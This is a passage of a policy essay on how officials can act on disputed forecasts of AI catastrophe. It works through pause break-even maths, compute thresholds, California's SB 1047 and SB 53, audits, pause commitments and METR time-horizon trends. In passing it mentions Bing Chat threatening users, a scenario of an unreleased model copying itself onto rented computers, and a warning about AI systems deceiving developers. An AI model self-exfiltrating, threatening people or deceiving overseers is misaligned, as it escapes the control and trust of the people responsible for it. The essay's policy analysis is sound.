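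If the risk is 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' estimate, the pause would save 0.2 units and lose 1. If the risk is 5%, the pause would save 2.5 units and still lose 1, so it would be worthwhile only under the higher estimate.

In general, the break-even probability is the cost of the pause divided by the product of the harm and the share of the risk that the pause removes. The harm is 100 throughout the table.

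| Cost of the pause | Removes half the risk | Removes a tenth | Removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

In six of the nine cases, forecasts of 0.4% and 5% lead to the same decision. Both justify a very low-cost pause that removes half the risk, and neither justifies a pause that costs 1 and removes a tenth. An official should therefore find out how much a measure would cost and achieve before settling which group of forecasters is right. Similarly, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, without predicting the actual probability.

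The figure of 100 for the harm is invented, and many people would say extinction is far worse than 100 short pauses. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a government counts everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny probability of extinction seems to justify any restriction. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

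But a larger harm also gives more weight to any chance that the pause would backfire, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pause halves the risk and a 40% chance that it increases the risk by half. On average, the pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, and the break-even probability is 10%. If both chances are 50%, the pause removes nothing on average and isn't worth its cost, however bad the catastrophe would be.

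The superforecasters' 0.4% covers the whole period to 2100, and most of the researchers behind the 5% answered a question with no deadline. A six-month pause might therefore affect only a small part of either risk, and neither figure estimates how much it would avert.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it isn't clear what the risk "without intervention" means for AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless here. That goes too far, since an official can still compare the risk under two specified policies. An extinction estimate alone isn't enough for that comparison.

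If the minister does have to combine the two estimates, her choice of method can change the decision. Their ordinary average, 2.7%, is high enough to justify the pause, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is only 1.4%, which is too low. The ordinary average is the right one for a decision based on expected costs, because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. If she weights the estimates unequally, the average passes 2% once the 5% estimate has a weight of about 35%, so she can favour the pause even if she thinks the lower estimate is more likely to be right.

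### Waiting for better evidence

The minister could also wait. Suppose she thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. Pausing now has an expected benefit of 1.35 and a cost of 1, so the net gain is 0.35. If she could first find out which estimate was right, she would pause only if it was 5%. She would then gain 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average. The information is therefore worth the difference between 0.75 and 0.35, which is 0.4, or 40% of the cost of the pause.

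Waiting is worthwhile only if a later pause would still work. If companies progress so far in the meantime that the later pause would remove only a third of the risk, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.33, and pausing now is slightly better.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the answer to even the best near-term question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and worried forecasters. An official who waits for forecasters to agree about extinction will probably have to decide before they do. She is more likely to learn something from narrower questions, such as whether safeguards hold under attack.

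Even a small chance of learning which estimate is right has some value. On the same assumptions, a law with a one-in-ten chance of revealing this would be worth up to 4% of the cost of the pause. A sceptic who gives the 5% estimate only a 10% chance of being right wouldn't pause, but a reliable answer should still be worth 15% of that cost to him. People who disagree strongly about the risk can therefore agree to collect evidence about it.

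Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also argue that regulators should begin by making the risks easier to identify and study. They warn that a government demanding strong evidence before it regulates may never get it, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

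### Thresholds based on computing power

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

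Both rules rely on a forecast that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most computing power, not on a forecast of when that will happen. Even if that is true, a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, according to the 2025 report card on Cotra's and Davidson's models. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds.

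The computing power used to train a model is also becoming a less informative measure. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have increasingly come from techniques that companies apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. That extra computation doesn't count towards the training total.

If the forecast behind a threshold is wrong, the rule misses some dangerous models and burdens the developers of some harmless ones. The European Commission can limit the damage by changing the threshold or designating a model that falls below it. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

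### California's veto and its disclosure law

California's legislature tried to impose much heavier duties at a similar threshold with its 2024 bill SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut such a model down, and to withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have needed an independent audit every year.

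The bill relied on a forecast that models of this size would soon be capable of such harm. Opponents in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by Casper and colleagues, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored how people would use the models.

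The veto also relied on a forecast that nothing irreversible would happen before better evidence arrived. No AI model is known to have caused mass casualties since then, but this is weak support for the veto. Even if the annual risk were 2%, there would be a 96% chance of two years without such an event. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

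When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they argued that evidence isn't limited to observed harm. For example, they wrote, people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and encourage outside checks.

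The legislature turned much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and say how they applied it to each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law again uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't require audits or let the state block a release.

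SB 53 depends much less on any forecast of catastrophe than SB 1047 did. If the estimates of risk are far too high, the law will have made some wealthy companies do unnecessary paperwork. If they are right, the law may give a useful warning, but it won't stop a dangerous model, and officials will need other powers to act on the warning. The law also leaves companies to describe their own risks, and a company's statement can be strictly accurate but tell the public little, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

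### Audits and promises to stop

The audit laws of 2026 address this weakness by requiring outsiders to check what companies say. They rely on a forecast that auditors will have enough access and skill to notice a danger in time. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and still thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which suggests this may be difficult. If auditors miss a danger, the audit could make things worse by reassuring officials who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

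An auditor also needs a standard to check against. If the law requires only that a company follow its own safety policy, the company can pass the audit by weakening the policy.

Many of these policies contain if-then commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests in such commitments to tripwires, because they require a response whenever a capability appears, without anyone having to predict the date. But a company still has to forecast whether its tests will detect the capability before it does harm, and whether a safeguard will be ready. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers have published very different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

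Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. The paper also describes experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies that disagree about which capabilities are dangerous may have the same problem.

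A developer's commitment to pause can weaken when competitors don't make the same commitment, as Anthropic's did. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Mengesha notes that Anthropic later allowed itself to lower the required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

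Anthropic could have made this change without becoming less worried about AI. A company that pauses alone removes less of the risk, because its rivals keep developing AI. In the worked example, if the pause removes a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 20%. The original promise made the most sense if rivals or governments were going to adopt similar rules. If they didn't, Anthropic would have to fall behind, break its promise or change it.

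The new version relies on a different forecast, that a company will have a comfortable lead when it most needs to stop. This seems doubtful to me, because close competition is one of the main reasons to expect companies to neglect safety, and the promise no longer applies when competition is close.

### A forecast used against regulation

Officials have also cited forecasts as a reason not to regulate. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those narratives had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent, but that the best models were instead performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that year that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

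August 2025 was too early to test the best-known forecast of an AI takeoff. *AI 2027* put the leap to superintelligence in 2027, so it also predicted no takeoff by that date. Sacks's argument counted only against people who had expected one by then.

Sacks's claim has held up in part. No company has left all its rivals far behind, and METR judged in June 2026 that OpenAI's newest model was not far ahead of the competition. But METR's November report suggests that AI is now speeding up research considerably at one leading company, the process Sacks said the evidence contradicted. OpenAI's own data show a much smaller change. Saying that rapid takeoff has begun would therefore be as premature as saying in 2025 that the prediction had failed.

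Sacks acknowledged that the race could change, but he gave no probability or date for a future takeoff, so nobody can score his forecast. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration mainly objected to companies having to follow 50 different sets of rules, so it is unclear how much the claim about takeoff influenced the decision. If officials rely on such a claim and it is wrong, they lose time they could have spent preparing.

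### Planning with scenarios and ranges

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Officials would similarly look for plausible AI scenarios with serious consequences and inadequate preparation, then ask what they could do about them.

They also recommend separating policies that depend on a date from those that don't. Government experts who can evaluate AI systems will be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it might arrive soon. Different policies also need different evidence. Security rules should respond to what models can do in tests, while help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs, provided the government has already set up the programmes.

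Officials would then reconsider their plans at certain milestones, such as when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues are wary of making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but policy hardly changed.

This is good advice about preparation, but officials can't avoid probabilities entirely. Anyone who calls a scenario plausible has already judged it likely enough to deserve attention. Scenarios are more useful for choosing cheap preparations than for deciding whether to impose an expensive pause, because the value of a pause depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

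Mengesha and colleagues go further and try to plan without probabilities. Their example is Britain's official risk register, which ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020. The government prepared for influenza, but its plans did not allow for a disease that spread through people with no symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it is likely to miss many of the dangers that AI forecasters disagree about.

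Mengesha and colleagues instead ask which abilities a government would need in many different crises. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down. The researchers rated such abilities under several decision rules, including choosing what helps in most futures and insuring against the worst ones. Under most of the rules, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top.

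The researchers regard this ranking as provisional because they rated only 13 of 65 abilities and did the rating themselves. Their method also counts the scenarios in which an ability helps, giving each scenario equal weight as if all were equally likely, so the choice of scenarios affects the result. They know of this problem from the United States, where 12 of 15 official planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed preparations towards it.

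Bengio and colleagues use ranges partly because they advise governments with very different views. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of their advisory panel, and their report recommends no specific policies. They treat everything from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration as plausible, which makes it harder for a reader to mistake one group's date for settled fact. But a minister can't determine from such a wide range whether a particular measure is worthwhile.

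### When proof would come too late

Both approaches face a harder test when a risk becomes obvious only after it is too late to prepare. Casper and colleagues list past cases in which industries used calls for more evidence to delay action, including tobacco, acid rain and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". These cases show that waiting can do serious harm, but because the list includes only warnings that turned out to be right, we can't tell from it how often waiting is a mistake.

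Loss of control over AI could be another such case. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly deceive their developers, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to do the necessary research and build the necessary institutions. It added that governments must consider the cost of preparing for a danger that may never materialise.

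In California, 15 months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day its much weaker successor took effect. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of AI models (the length of tasks they can complete) grows about elevenfold in that period. Suppose legislators want a law in force before models can complete tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours). If the law took as long as California's, they would have to start when the horizon reached about 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was already at least 16 hours.

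At the older rate of one doubling every 207 days, legislators who want a law in place before models reach a one-month horizon could wait to start until the horizon reached about 36 hours. By late November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so at either rate those legislators should already have started. They don't have to settle the argument about doubling times before they begin drafting. This doesn't show that a model with a one-month horizon would be dangerous, since METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

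By the same calculation, Sarma and colleagues' suggested trigger would leave too little time to pass a law like California's. If officials wait to reconsider their plans until AI can complete two-week projects, they will have only about four and a half months before it can complete month-long ones, assuming the 131-day rate. That is enough time to use powers they already have. Sarma and colleagues recognise that some preparations may not be ready in time, so they recommend starting now with the ones that officials can carry out quickly.

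Ranges do worse on this test. A minister who reads Bengio and colleagues will learn that dramatic acceleration is plausible, but not when she has to start preparing for it. Their estimates also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 they described AI agents as reliable on tasks of about half an hour, and that spring METR measured three to four hours. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

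A legislature can make waiting for evidence less risky by deciding in advance who may order a pause, on what evidence, for how long and how a company can appeal. An official could then order a pause within weeks of the evidence appearing, when it might still remove much of the risk. A pause based on a bad forecast could do harm, so the law should make every pause expire unless someone outside the agency that ordered it reviews the evidence and agrees to renew it.
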